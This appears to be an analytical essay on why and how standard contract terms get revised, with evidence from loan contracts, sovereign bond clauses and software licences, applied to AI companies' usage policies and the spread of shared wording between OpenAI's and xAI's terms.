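A bad term can survive even when everyone knows about it. Lenders in the leveraged-loan market complain that contracts give borrowers too much freedom to move collateral out of reach, pay dividends and put other lenders ahead of them, but they keep signing these contracts. According to Buccola and Hoffman, even lawyers who specialise in representing borrowers sometimes admit off the record that the terms favour their clients too much.

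Buccola and Hoffman argue that many of these are "precedent terms", their name for terms that the two sides don't price but settle by arguing from recent deals. One example is the limit on the interest rate of a borrower's later debt. Such terms keep varying because the deals differ too much for one standard to suit them all. Sometimes terms also go unpriced because of when they are negotiated. In some mergers, the parties agree on the price before their lawyers settle most of the other terms.

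Participants in the loan market told Buccola and Hoffman that they don't trade one such term for another, so a lender who concedes one gets nothing in return. Buccola and Hoffman think arguing from precedent is still useful to both sides, because it limits how much either can take and helps them avoid deadlock. Arguing from precedent also means that no one has to defend a bad term once it is common.

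Chowdhury and colleagues' interviews, some of them about the same loan market, describe lawyers who accept flawed clauses without contesting them, while Buccola and Hoffman describe intense negotiation. Both accounts could be right if lawyers negotiate the parts that vary and copy the text around them.

Contract terms can still change when lawyers argue from precedent. According to a study that Buccola and Hoffman cite, the average loan to an American public company had about half as many financial covenants (promises by the borrower to stay within set financial limits) in 2019 as in 1997. A borrower that wins a small concession can cite it in the next negotiation, so terms can change a lot over time without anyone having proposed the whole change.

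Buccola and Hoffman doubt that careless lawyers could also explain this. They cite Roberto Tallarita's study of companies that go public with two classes of shares, an arrangement that can keep the existing managers in control. The terms of these arrangements are clear, easy to change and obviously important to investors, so a lawyer could hardly hide a bad one. Yet companies cluster around the same values for years and then move sharply to new ones, which is good evidence against hidden neglect in that market. For loans, the argument relies more on interviews, and lenders who call the terms unreasonable may be doing so partly to get better ones.

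Precedent probably matters less for a usage policy, because the company doesn't have to persuade most customers that a new ban is normal. They accept it with a click or stop using the service. Precedent probably matters more when the company's lawyers negotiate with a large business or a government, which can ask why it should accept a restriction that another supplier has dropped. Outsiders often can't see what other buyers agreed to, so lawyers who have worked on many of these contracts would have an advantage. Usage policies are public, though, so a sales team that opposes a new rule can easily check whether any competitor has it.

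## What makes drafters finally revise a standard term?

Even lawyers who copy a clause without thinking should look at it again when a court gives it a meaning they dislike. The best-documented test of this is the pari passu clause, a standard term in bonds that governments sell to foreign investors. After the first unwelcome ruling, the market took about fourteen years to start changing the clause on a large scale.

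### A clause that few lawyers could explain

*Pari passu* is Latin for "with equal step". In a traditional pari passu clause, a government promises that its bonds will rank equally with its other unsecured foreign debt. When a company goes bankrupt, creditors of equal rank get the same share of whatever is left. Countries can't go bankrupt, so it isn't obvious what equal rank gives their creditors. The clause is over a century old, and Adams notes that no evidence from the time shows its original purpose.

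Peru guaranteed foreign loans to two Peruvian banks in 1983 and later defaulted. Bratton's *Pari Passu and a Distressed Sovereign's Rational Choices* describes how most of the lenders agreed in 1996 to swap the old debt for new bonds that paid less. The hedge fund Elliott Associates refused the swap and won a court judgment instead. Investors call a creditor like this a holdout.

Judgments against countries are hard to enforce, so Elliott tried to stop Peru from paying its other creditors. Those payments went through Euroclear, a clearing house in Brussels. A commercial court there refused to block them, but in September 2000 the Brussels Court of Appeal did so after hearing only Elliott's side. Arnold & Porter's *Pari Passu Means What Now* (2006), a law firm's account of the case, quotes the judges' view that under the clause the debt "should be diminished equally towards all creditors in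 proportion to their claim". Peru was about to miss a deadline on the new bonds, so it paid Elliott the full judgment with interest.

To see why this worried the market, suppose a country owes 100 to each of two creditors, and one agrees to accept 50. If the clause covers only legal rank, the country can pay that creditor 50 and leave the holdout to sue. If it also covers payment, a court can block the 50 until the holdout gets its share. The holdout can then demand close to 100, and the cooperative creditor may hold out too next time.

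### Why the bonds stayed the same

The clause looked easy to fix, since drafters could delete it or add a sentence ruling out the Brussels reading, but they rarely did either. Gulati and Scott asked why in over 200 interviews for *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*. Most of the lawyers had no coherent account of where the clause came from or what it meant, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship.

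*Variation in Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) sorts drafters' reasons for leaving the clause alone into four groups. Nobody wanted to go first, because investors like standard wording and might react badly to a change. Some lawyers expected a better court to correct the mistake. Governments also had a lot of old debt with the same clause, and if their new bonds ruled out proportional payment, a judge might conclude that the old ones required it. Finally, the officials and bankers who sold the bonds would probably have left their jobs before any default.

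In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott put much of the blame for unrevised terms on large law firms. They describe firms under financial pressure to handle many deals, which leaves little room for improving the forms. They also found that litigators, who see contracts fail, rarely work with the lawyers who draft them.

Adams objects that fast, centralised drafting should make a clause easier to fix, since a firm can correct its master copy. Adams adds that most lawyers work outside large firms but draft in much the same way. In 2005, only 16% of American lawyers in private practice worked at firms with more than 100 lawyers. This is a good objection to a general theory of bad drafting, but it matters less for government bonds, where a few large firms did much of the work.

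### The Argentine litigation

The hedge fund NML Capital, an Elliott affiliate, later made the same argument against Argentina, which had defaulted in 2001. In December 2011 a federal judge in New York agreed, and the appeals court affirmed the ruling in 2012. The appeals judges relied on the particular wording of Argentina's clause, and in 2013 they added that governments and lenders were free to write a different one.

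Lawyers could hardly have missed this case, which the Financial Times alone covered in more than a hundred articles and blog posts. To see how drafters responded, Choi and colleagues examined 691 foreign-law bond offerings by 90 governments between June 2011 and December 2016, and found four versions of the clause.

| Version | What the government promises | Risk from holdouts after the 2011 ruling | Share of offerings in 2011 | Share in 2016 |
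|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank equally (the traditional version) | Equal rank with other debt | Low | 22.6% | 69.4% |
| Rank equally in payment | Equal rank "in right of payment" | High (medium before the ruling) | 30.2% | 8.3% |
| Pay equally | Equal rank and proportional payment | High | 0% | 0.8% |
| Mandatory law | One of the above, subject to the country's own law | Lowest | 47.2% | 21.5% |

Argentina had promised equal rank in payment. Other governments kept using that wording for years, and its share of offerings was higher in 2013, at 34%, than in 2011. By September 2014, only three of the governments that had used it had switched to the traditional wording.

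Some governments instead added text around the clause, either warning investors about the ruling or stating that they did not understand the clause to require proportional payment. This was safer than editing the clause because it gave a judge less reason to read the old bonds differently. Latin American governments and those that had recently defaulted, which had more reason to fear holdouts, were especially likely to do this.

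In October 2014, lawyers and officials discussed reform at Columbia Law School, the New York Fed and the annual meeting of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The share of offerings using the traditional version then rose from 26% in 2014 to 47.5% in 2015 and 69.4% in 2016. Two of the researchers had organised the Columbia meeting to find out why nobody was revising the clause, and they acknowledge they may have inadvertently helped to change it.

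Choi and colleagues treat these meetings as the turning point, but other obstacles disappeared around the same time. In June 2014, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal, which ended the hope that a higher court would correct the ruling. In August, a trade association for the bond markets published a model clause. The lawyers had said they were waiting for the courts and were afraid to go first, and the timing alone can't show which mattered more.

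The evidence for the worry about old debt is better. Before October 2014, governments that had sold no bonds in the previous five years or so used Argentina's version in 13.5% of their offerings, compared with 32.9% for established borrowers. After the meetings, the two groups used much the same wording. If established borrowers had preferred the riskier clause, the gap should have lasted.

In December 2016 the New York judge explained that the original decision had rested partly on Argentina's bad behaviour towards its creditors and the court. By then, much of the market had changed the wording.

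### Design or accident?

The New York courts assumed that sophisticated parties who use different words mean different things, which would imply that each government had picked its version of the clause deliberately. The legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Shmuel Leshem have similarly argued that a government might accept some risk from holdouts because that risk discourages it from borrowing carelessly.

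If the differences in wording were deliberate, only governments with Argentina's wording needed to act after the ruling, and they should have looked for new language that restored the medium level of risk. If instead drafters had tinkered with a clause they didn't understand and later drafters had copied the results, all governments should have moved to a single version once they could do so safely, whatever their existing wording.

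Most of the evidence suggests that drafters revise standard terms by accident. From October 2014, Choi and colleagues recorded ten switches away from Argentina's version of the clause, but also 17 changes by governments that had the mandatory-law version. In 12 of those 17, the government removed the exception for its own law, even though that exception had given it the best protection against holdouts. Drafters also converged on the narrowest definition of which debts the clause covered, although "external indebtedness" and "all obligations" obviously mean different things.

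The IMF had recommended the traditional version and published reports on its progress, so some governments may have switched under pressure. Choi and colleagues reply that 22 of the 24 governments that moved to safer or more standard wording also acted against holdouts in ways the IMF hadn't asked for. This makes it unlikely that the IMF forced them to accept less risk than they wanted. The argument is weaker for the 12 that gave up protection, because the IMF may have wanted everyone to use the same clause.

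To adopt the common wording, a government might also have given up a distinction it once cared about. So the bonds don't prove that every variation was an accident, but they are a good reason not to read much into small differences between standard documents, including AI companies' usage policies.

### How a new standard takes over

Bond lawyers had fixed a related clause much faster. In the 1990s, most bonds under New York law required every bondholder's consent to a change in the payment terms, which gave holdouts their power. A collective action clause lets a large majority, usually 75%, bind the rest. After the Brussels ruling, reformers considered changing both clauses but could get agreement only on the voting rules, which changed across the market between late 2001 and mid-2003.

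Choi and colleagues suggest that the new voting rules, which ran to several pages, were easier to reform than the few lines of the pari passu clause because everyone understood them. Nobody was sure what pari passu meant, so there was no agreed meaning to restore. Choi and colleagues concede that the clauses serve different purposes and that other explanations are possible. The voting rules were reformed faster, but the reform was incomplete because a holdout could still block the vote by buying more than a quarter of a bond issue, as happened with some Greek bonds.

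*The Dynamics of Contract Evolution* (Choi, Gulati and Posner, 2012) also uses the change in voting rules as the basis for a general three-stage model of how standard terms evolve. The study covered more than 700 bonds that about 75 governments issued between 1990 and mid-2011. It recorded the vote needed to change payment terms, four related features such as whether a government could vote bonds it owned, and which lawyers and banks worked on each deal.

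In stage one, a standard form dominates and nobody experiments. Between 1990 and 1994, 80% of the 35 New York bonds in the sample used the same voting rules, which required unanimity to change payment terms, and no new set of rules appeared.

Stage two begins with shocks that make people doubt the form, in this case Mexico's crisis in 1995, the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 and Argentina's default in 2001. Marginal players start to experiment, while the large ones defend a standard they know well. Bosnia, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Egypt, which tried different rules, were in the lowest quarter by number of deals, as were their law firms. Even so, the old standard's share rose to 86%. Gelpern and Gulati (2006) report in *Public Symbol in Private Contract* that almost nobody noticed when Kazakhstan let 75% of bondholders change the key terms in 1997.

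In stage three, the large players decide that change is coming and compete to write the new standard. The IMF had proposed a bankruptcy court for countries in 2002, and the US Treasury had endorsed collective action clauses. Mexico and Brazil had been openly sceptical of the clauses, but both introduced their own versions in 2003, as did Turkey and Uruguay. Mexico used the same 75% threshold as Kazakhstan, and this time the financial world noticed. Mexico's version appeared in 55% of New York bonds from 2002 to 2011, while the old standard fell to 17%.

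Large law firms had a commercial reason to join in, because a firm that wrote the standard could sell its expertise in it. Adoption started slowly, rose rapidly and then levelled off, following the S-shaped curve that researchers often find for new products.

The model fits the New York bonds well, but the evidence for its claim about who moves first comes from only a few governments. It fits English-law bonds less well, where majority voting was already normal and the shocks were more distant. Greece and Denmark, both large issuers, were among the early experimenters, and by 2011 no version had more than about 30% of the market.

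Earlier research had credited large firms. Choi and Gulati, in *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts*, found that lawyers with many government clients drove the shift to collective action clauses after an initial lull. Both findings can be right, because Kazakhstan used the clauses first and Mexico's lawyers later brought them into widespread use.

### When one side writes the form

A software company writing a consumer licence has much less reason than a bond issuer to worry about how readers will react to unusual wording, since few consumers read the licence and none can negotiate it. If coordination were the main obstacle to revision, these licences should change more easily than bond terms.

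Many standard terms stay the same for years. In *Set in Stone?* (2013), Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor tracked 32 terms in the licences of 264 software companies from 2003 to 2010. At least one of these terms changed in 39% of the licences. None changed in the other 61%, even though each company could have rewritten its licence without anyone's agreement.

Most of the changes favoured the seller. Sellers were also more likely to adopt terms that courts had become willing to enforce, so they apparently paid more attention to rulings than the bond lawyers did. But a software seller could learn from a ruling that it could safely add a term it wanted, whereas the bond lawyers learned that a term they already used was dangerous, and correcting it might have made their old contracts look worse.

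In *Learning in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*, Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler argue that sellers revise a term when they can learn from experience what it costs them. For some terms, whether they can learn this depends on what they chose at the start. Young, large and fast-growing companies made more changes, as did companies with in-house lawyers. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler point out that in-house lawyers work closely with management and are more likely to hear how a term has worked out.

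Suppose a warranty is worth 10 to each customer and costs the seller either 4 or 18, with equal probability. The average cost is 11, so a seller that looks only at the first year would refuse to offer it. But a seller that offers it for a year finds out the true cost. If the cost is 4, the seller keeps the warranty and makes 6 per customer in the second year. If it is 18, the seller drops the warranty and makes nothing. The average gain in the second year is 3, which more than covers the expected loss of 1 in the first. A seller that disclaims the warranty avoids the risk but never finds out what the warranty would have cost.

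The seller that offered the warranty is therefore more likely to change its terms later. Software licences from 2003 to 2010 match this prediction. *Learning in Standard Form Contracts*, Marotta-Wurgler and Dari-Mattiacci's later summary of the study, reports that when only one option for a term let the seller learn, the term was several times more likely to change if the seller had started with that option. When the seller could learn equally much from either option, the starting choice made no difference.

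That comparison suggests that sellers with unusually generous terms were not just drifting back towards the norm, since drift alone should have affected the other terms too. However, sellers in this model learn only about their own costs and what customers will pay, so they would learn nothing from a term that harms people who never complain to them.

A law can make companies revise the standard terms it covers without prompting them to reconsider the rest of the contract. The US CARD Act of 2009 restricted late fees and over-limit fees, among other things. Oren Bar-Gill and Ryan Bubb (2012), in *Credit Card Pricing*, found that credit card issuers changed the terms the law required them to change and little else.

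### When revision happens

In all these markets, a bad term could go unchanged for a long time. Drafters were more likely to revise one when they expected to lose money by keeping it. Governments that had recently defaulted added explanations to their bonds before most others did, and software sellers changed warranties that had cost them money. Card issuers, who profited from their fees, kept them until a law required a change.

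Having a replacement that someone had already tried also helped. The bond market returned to an old version of the pari passu clause, and Mexico used a voting threshold that Kazakhstan had used six years earlier. Software sellers adopted terms that courts had approved. Where investors wanted uniform wording, drafters also needed a sign that others would make the same change, which a meeting or a large issuer could provide. Software companies didn't need such a sign, but most of those in the sample changed none of the 32 terms, so coordination can't be the only obstacle.

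The studies disagree about who revises first. Small countries with little-known law firms were the first to experiment with New York voting rules, but the software companies that revised most were large as well as young. Even the two bond studies are hard to reconcile. After the Argentine ruling, governments that used one of the three busiest law firms were about six times as likely to add explanatory text early on, although this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for Latin American borrowers. Perhaps large firms are willing to explain a standard clause but not to replace it.

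They also differ on how much outside pressure achieves. Nearly all the governments that changed their pari passu clauses went further than the IMF had asked, while card issuers did no more than the law required. This is probably because most governments already wanted protection from holdouts and were waiting for each other to act, so a recommendation was enough. Card issuers were making money from the old terms, so a recommendation would probably have changed nothing.

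## What does contract research predict for AI safety terms?

An AI company that writes a usage policy is in much the same position as the software sellers, because it can change the text without anyone's agreement. When it negotiates with a large customer, its lawyers are more like the bond lawyers. The research therefore predicts different things for usage policies and negotiated contracts. Predictions about whether the wording changes are fairly easy to test, but judging whether the new wording is better is harder and requires a definition of "better."

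### What would count as an improvement?

A good safety term covers a risk that current models pose and states a rule that a user can apply. The company can enforce it, and it reaches the people who could do the harm.

Anthropic's ban on weapons development does well on coverage and clarity. Anthropic can enforce it more easily against a business customer than against one person using Duck.ai. The ban doesn't apply to people who download another company's model.

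Coverage and clarity often conflict. IPsoft's ban on "harmful or unethical" purposes covers almost any new danger, but users have to guess what it means. A precise list is easy to apply but goes out of date. A revision therefore improves a term if the term now passes a test it used to fail and still passes the others. If the term starts passing one test but starts failing another, the result is mixed. The tests don't measure how much harm a term prevents, which outsiders can rarely find out.

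Frequent revision is weak evidence that terms are improving. Between 2003 and 2010, the software licences that Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler studied grew by more than a quarter, from an average of 1,517 words to 1,938. Over the same years, the share that let the seller collect or pass on customers' personal information rose from 5% to 10%. Conversely, a clear ban on building bombs might remain adequate for a decade without revision.

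### Six predictions

| Terms | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies for hosted models | They change often, and large companies with in-house lawyers lead | Most large developers go over two years without changing a prohibition, or small ones revise just as often |
| Individual rules in those policies | Rules change most where the company sees the misuse itself | Rules on misuse the company rarely sees change as often |
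| Direction of the changes | They tend to favour the company | Most changes put duties on the company or ban profitable uses without outside pressure |
| Licences on released weights | The wording stays fixed, and clauses disappear as people copy and adapt the models | Most adapted models keep the clauses, or developers manage to update the terms of copies already downloaded |
| Negotiated business contracts | Clauses lag behind usage policies, then change in bursts after a prominent event | Clauses change steadily or keep pace with the policies |
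| Terms that a law requires | The required wording changes and little else does | Companies also rewrite their other safety terms, in either direction |

Only 39% of software companies changed any of the 32 terms in their licences over seven years, even though they didn't need anyone else's agreement. If those changes were spread evenly, a licence had about a 7% chance of changing in a given year. AI companies are equally free to change their usage policies, and the leading ones should do so much more often. They are large, young and growing fast and employ their own lawyers, all of which were associated with more revision among software companies. The two-year limit in the table is a judgement, but it is lenient for a field that changes this quickly.

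The prediction about visible misuse comes from research on how sellers learn. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler looked at terms where only one version gave sellers feedback. Sellers who started with that version later changed the term 7.2% of the time, compared with 3.4% for other sellers. The difference was the same between terms within a single licence, so it wasn't caused by some companies revising all their terms. The best test for AI also compares rules within one company's policy.

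A company that hosts its model can see people trying to write scam emails or get around its safeguards, but not what someone does in a laboratory after closing the chat. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler warn that terms without feedback can become "black holes", which stay in the contract after they have lost their purpose or meaning. A clause on biological weapons could become one, and the company might get no clear feedback on it until a disaster. But AI companies also test their own models for dangerous abilities, which gives them information that software sellers never had. If these tests lead to revisions, rules on rare harms could change as often as rules on scams, and the finding about software contracts wouldn't apply to AI terms.

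The evidence that changes favour the drafter is consistent but modest. The law's default rules for software sales are fairly friendly to customers, and the share of licence terms that matched them fell from 69.2% to 66.7%. Safety terms are harder to judge because a new ban can help both the company and the public. It gives the company a reason to close an account and someone else to blame, although it may lose the company some sales. Counting new bans therefore can't test whether changes favour the drafter. Changes that set the company's interests against the public's are more informative, such as a wider power to make exceptions for valued customers, or a promise to monitor for misuse.

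Licences on released weights are likely to stay fixed because the developer can't recall the copies. Behavioural-use clauses are likely to disappear as models are adapted, because people who adapt a model have to choose a licence for the result, and many will choose a familiar one. In the contracts Nyarko studied, a clause missing from the first draft usually stayed missing. Similarly, a developer who starts from Apache 2.0 has no behavioural-use clauses and little reason to add them to a licence that other people's lawyers already know. RAIL licences are meant to prevent this by requiring each recipient to pass the clauses on, but that works only if recipients read and follow the requirement.

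Negotiated clauses should lag because both sides have to agree and their lawyers argue from earlier deals. The prediction that clauses will change in bursts is based mainly on government bonds, where drafters largely kept a risky version of the pari passu clause for years and then mostly abandoned it between late 2014 and 2016. This prediction is easy to confirm by accident, because prominent AI news appears in almost any month and some of it will precede any cluster of changes. A fair test would pick the event first, then check whether clauses changed faster afterwards than before.

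The last prediction relies on one study of one law. Bar-Gill and Bubb found that annual fees and interest rates on purchases changed little after the American credit card law of 2009 restricted other fees. Economists had reason to expect wider effects, since card issuers could have raised other charges to recover the lost revenue. Bar-Gill and Bubb took this result as evidence that issuers had some market power.

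The EU's disclosure rule should lead companies to publish their policies without adding many bans. China's list of 31 risks should lead companies to ban those risks and few others. The prediction would be wrong if companies responded to a law by either tightening or loosening the terms it doesn't mention.

### Do the terms follow risk or reputation?

These predictions assume that drafters revise unevenly, often for reasons unrelated to the danger to the public. Rational updating is a more optimistic account, in which companies keep learning how people misuse their models and revise the terms as the risks change, without needing a scandal or a lawsuit. Marotta-Wurgler and Dari-Mattiacci note in their summary for the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that companies also learn from competitors, litigation, new technology and news reports, so they can learn even without direct feedback. If rational updating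 is right, companies should revise their rules on little-known risks as well as famous ones. They should also delete rules that no longer matter, and their negotiated contracts shouldn't lag far behind.

*The Contract as Social Artifact* (Suchman, 2003) proposes that sociologists study contracts as both tools and symbols. It is hard to test whether a clause works, because courts, legislatures and markets also affect the outcome, so people judge a contract partly by whether it looks like one a competent company would sign. Suchman points out that liability waivers appear even where they are almost certainly unenforceable, and compares a business without the expected paperwork to a doctor without a lab coat. If AI safety terms work this way, companies will probably revise them when their reputation is at stake, copy respected rivals' terms, and keep clauses that nobody enforces.

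Suchman calls the argument speculative, but later research on bonds gives it some support. Gelpern and Gulati interviewed over 100 investors, lawyers, economists and officials about the shift to collective action clauses in government bonds. In private, few interviewees described the new clauses as an effective response to financial crises, and many said the change was unimportant. They explained their own part as a mixture of symbolic gesture and political manoeuvre. Gelpern and Gulati's *Feel-Good Formalism* describes terms that sophisticated parties sign even though any drafter who thinks about them knows they have little practical value.

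The same thing seems to happen in consumer contracts. In case studies of online platforms, Hoffman treats Airbnb's terms as a way to solve a public relations crisis, and the dating app Bumble's terms as a way to distinguish the company from Tinder.

A useful term can also spread slowly because it looks bad. Suchman cites Davis and Greve's research on two devices from the takeover battles of the 1980s. Golden parachutes, large payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover, had the stronger economic case. But poison pills, which make a hostile takeover extremely expensive, spread much faster, partly because golden parachutes looked greedy.

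An unused clause isn't necessarily symbolic, though. Grain traders' contracts usually require official scales, although the traders mostly weigh shipments themselves. According to the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, whom Suchman cites, the rule is there for an arbitrator to apply if the relationship breaks down. An AI company might never sue anyone over its weapons clause but still rely on it to close an account.

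The two accounts differ most clearly when danger and publicity don't coincide. If one kind of misuse has grown with little press coverage while another has been in the news without becoming more common, a company that follows risk should revise its rule on the first, and a company that follows reputation should revise its rule on the second. Many real events fit both accounts, because a widely reported attack both informs the company and embarrasses it. In those cases, the company's other actions are useful evidence. If it also adjusted its classifiers or began closing accounts, it probably intended to enforce the new wording. If it only changed the text and announced it, concern for its reputation is the likelier explanation.

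Concern for reputation can still produce good terms if customers and journalists worry about the right dangers. It should improve what the terms cover more than how well the company enforces them, because anyone can read a policy but few outsiders can see whether the company applies it.

### Where the analogy is weak

AI risks change much faster than the risks in government bonds, where lawyers took about fourteen years to start correcting one clause on a large scale. Even a two-year delay could leave an AI policy several generations of models behind. But fast change also weakens one reason for keeping old wording. The learning benefits that Kahan and Klausner describe come partly from court rulings, and courts will rarely rule on a clause that lasts only a year or two.

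Bond issuers and software sellers also lose money from many of their own bad terms, while an AI developer may never learn that someone used its model to hurt a stranger. The research on learning is therefore a better guide to misuse that costs the developer money, such as fraud against its own service, than to misuse that harms only outsiders.

Technical safeguards are perhaps the most important difference. By 2010, about 12% of the software licences in the sample let the seller disable the program remotely if the customer broke the terms. A company that hosts an AI model can do far more, because it can screen each request. It might respond to a new danger by training a classifier without updating its policy, and the old wording would then make the company look slower than it is. A new ban could also add little if the model already refuses such requests. People who run downloaded weights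 on their own machines don't go through the developer's classifiers, so a missing clause in a model licence is better evidence of a real gap.

The record of AI safety terms is also short. The bond and software studies each compared hundreds of contracts, but only a few companies develop the most capable models, so one legal team's habits could look like an industry trend.

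## How similar are AI companies' usage policies, and how does wording spread?

In April 2024, AI companies' usage policies differed more than they would have if the companies had mostly copied each other. Klyman read 30 developers' policies line by line and found 127 distinct kinds of prohibited use. Anthropic's policy prohibited 69 of them, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi prohibited six.

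### What 30 developers prohibited in 2024

Misinformation and harassment appeared most often, in 26 policies each. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21, and weapons in only seven.

Klyman suggests that some developers were responding more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability, since more of them named misinformation than child sexual abuse material. But drafters may have worried equally about both and named only misinformation because all 30 policies also banned illegal content in general, which covers child abuse material but not most misinformation. That explanation is weaker for weapons, which 23 of the policies didn't mention, because a licensed manufacturer can design them legally.

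Developers protected their own business more consistently. Twenty-two of the 30 developers barred customers from using the developer's model output to train other models or from building a competing service, about three times as many as named weapons.

Developers that released their models' weights listed 24.5 prohibited uses on average, compared with 20 for those that didn't. The difference could easily be chance, because the standard deviation was about 15 among the 18 closed developers and 13.5 among the 12 open ones. If the gap is real, there are several possible explanations. Developers can rarely enforce a ban once people have downloaded the model, and Klyman points out that a ban nobody will enforce is easy to add. Klyman also notes that many open developers use Responsible AI Licences, which come with a long standard list. The sample leaves out open developers with no policy at all,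 which could also raise the open average.

Klyman's method is better for studying how companies copy wording than for studying how much protection their policies offer. Klyman counted a policy as naming a category only if its wording was nearly identical to the category's, so two companies that banned the same conduct in different words could appear to disagree.

### Why short policies look alike

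Klyman compared policies by their agreement rate, the share of the 127 categories that both policies name or both leave out. Counting shared omissions as agreement makes short policies look similar even when they name none of the same categories, as two invented pairs of policies show.

| | Two policies of 10 prohibitions, none shared | Two policies of 46 prohibitions, 30 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Categories both name | 0 | 30 |
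| Categories only one names | 20 | 32 |
| Categories neither names | 107 | 65 |
| Agreement rate | 107/127 = 0.84 | (30 + 65)/127 = 0.75 |
| Shared prohibitions as a fraction of all those listed | 0/20 = 0 | 30/62 = 0.48 |

By the agreement rate, the first pair is more alike. If we ignore the categories that neither policy names, the order reverses.

This matters for some of Klyman's results, which grouped the startups Reka and Together with TII as having very similar policies. Together named seven prohibited uses and TII six, so those two would have scored 0.90 for similarity even if they had no prohibition in common.

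Long policies have the opposite problem, because each prohibition that the other policy lacks lowers the score. Anthropic's policy named 69 prohibited uses and scored below 0.6 with that of every other developer whose models Amazon's cloud service offered, including Cohere, which named 46. Two lists of those lengths drawn at random from the 127 categories would score about 0.49 on average, so Anthropic and Cohere's score was not far above chance. Even if Anthropic had copied all of Cohere's prohibitions and added 23 of its own, the two would have scored only 0.82.

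A high score between longer policies is better evidence of copying. Two lists of 24 prohibitions, roughly the average for open developers, can score above 0.9 only if they share at least 18. BigScience, Databricks and BigCode (another research coalition) all scored above 0.9 with each other. BigScience and BigCode both used Responsible AI Licences, so a common template is the obvious explanation.

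### Five large companies in November 2025

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI (which makes the Grok models) and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It sorted the rules under 15 broad headings. Anthropic had rules under all 15, OpenAI under 13, Google under 10, DeepSeek under eight and xAI under seven. Only four subjects appeared in all five companies' terms: illegal activity, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the service itself.

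The ranking partly reflects how the researchers made the table. They took the headings from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own terms, so those two companies were bound to rank well. An empty cell also doesn't reliably mean that a company has no rule. For example, the table shows no rule on fraud for DeepSeek, although the researchers write in the text that all five companies address fraud, deception or scams.

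The table also leaves xAI blank on weapons and on attacks against computer systems. But xAI (2025) banned hacking and the development of "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction" in a policy from January of that year. SpaceXSI (2026), as the company is now called, has the same weapons line in its current policy, so the weapons ban was very probably in force when Davidson and colleagues collected the terms. OpenAI's policy still differs from xAI's because it also bans work on conventional weapons, which xAI never mentioned.

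Other differences have lasted. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google restricted sexually explicit content in general. OpenAI still doesn't, although its November 2026 policy bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises minors. Davidson and colleagues found no specific rule at xAI against non-consensual intimate images of adults. xAI's 2025 policy did ban pornographic likenesses of people, and its current policy explicitly bans "undressing or nudifying real persons".

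Anthropic and OpenAI match on 13 of these 15 headings, an agreement rate of 0.87. Their rate could not have exceeded 0.82 in Klyman's finer coding, because Anthropic named 23 more uses than OpenAI. The big companies agree more on which subjects need a rule than on what the rule should be. All five have rules to protect children, but Anthropic treats everyone under 18 as a child wherever they live, while DeepSeek also refers to the minimum age in the user's country.

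### A list that OpenAI and xAI share

Davidson and colleagues noticed that the companies gave much the same examples of high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's and xAI's wording is similar enough to trace how it spread.

| | OpenAI's terms, November 2023 | xAI's terms, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user may not do | Use output about a person for certain purposes | Make "high-stakes automated decisions" |
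| Effects that matter | "a legal or material impact" | Effects on "safety, legal or material rights, or well-being" |
| Areas listed | Credit, educational, employment, housing, insurance, legal, medical | The same seven, in the same order |
| End of the list | "other important decisions about them" | "other important decisions about or for them" |

OpenAI's version of the list came first. *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023) records it in OpenAI's terms of 14 November 2023, more than 13 months before xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) took effect. xAI had earlier terms, so it may have adopted the list before 2025.

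The identical order is weak evidence of copying, because the seven areas are listed alphabetically and two lawyers who independently chose and sorted the same areas would have produced the same list. The surrounding wording is better evidence. Both companies end the list with "other important decisions about", and both warn elsewhere of "incomplete, incorrect, or offensive Output" that doesn't represent the company's views. That warning also appeared in the terms that OpenAI (2024) dated 11 December, three weeks before xAI's.

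The first half of xAI's clause probably comes from OpenAI too. In January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect a person's "safety, rights or well-being". xAI's drafter seems to have combined that wording with the list from OpenAI's terms of service, though both companies could have used a common template.

The result is a different rule. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to summarise an applicant's references, reads the summary and turns the applicant down. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which still contain the 2023 clause, forbid this because the landlord used output about a person for a housing decision. xAI's clause doesn't, because a human made the decision. OpenAI's own usage policy prohibits high-stakes automation only "without human review", so an individual customer of OpenAI is subject to one rule that forbids the landlord's use and another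 that doesn't.

xAI put its clause under the heading "Not complying with laws or regulations". Many automated decisions about credit or insurance are legal, so a customer could argue that the clause covers only the illegal ones. The clause was still under that heading in August 2026.

By June 2025, xAI had changed "credit" to "financial credit" in its *Terms of Service*, which makes the meaning clearer but breaks the list's alphabetical order. If another company's terms begin the same list with "financial credit", they probably derive from xAI's version rather than OpenAI's.

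A company can also write a rule on this subject without drawing on either text. Salesforce (2025), which sells business software, forbids using its AI services in an "automated decision-making process" with legal or similar effects. This rule is closer to European data protection law than to anything in OpenAI's terms.

### Wording from European law

Several neighbouring rules in OpenAI's usage policy match Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists the uses of AI that the EU bans outright. One of these rules forbids "assessment or prediction of the risk of an individual committing a criminal offense" if it is based solely on profiling or personal traits. Article 5 covers systems that "assess or predict the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence" on much the same basis.

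| Subject | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | OpenAI's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting crime | Bans predictions based solely on profiling or personality, but exempts tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts | Bans the same predictions, with no stated exemption |
| Inferring emotions | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Has the same ban and the same exception |
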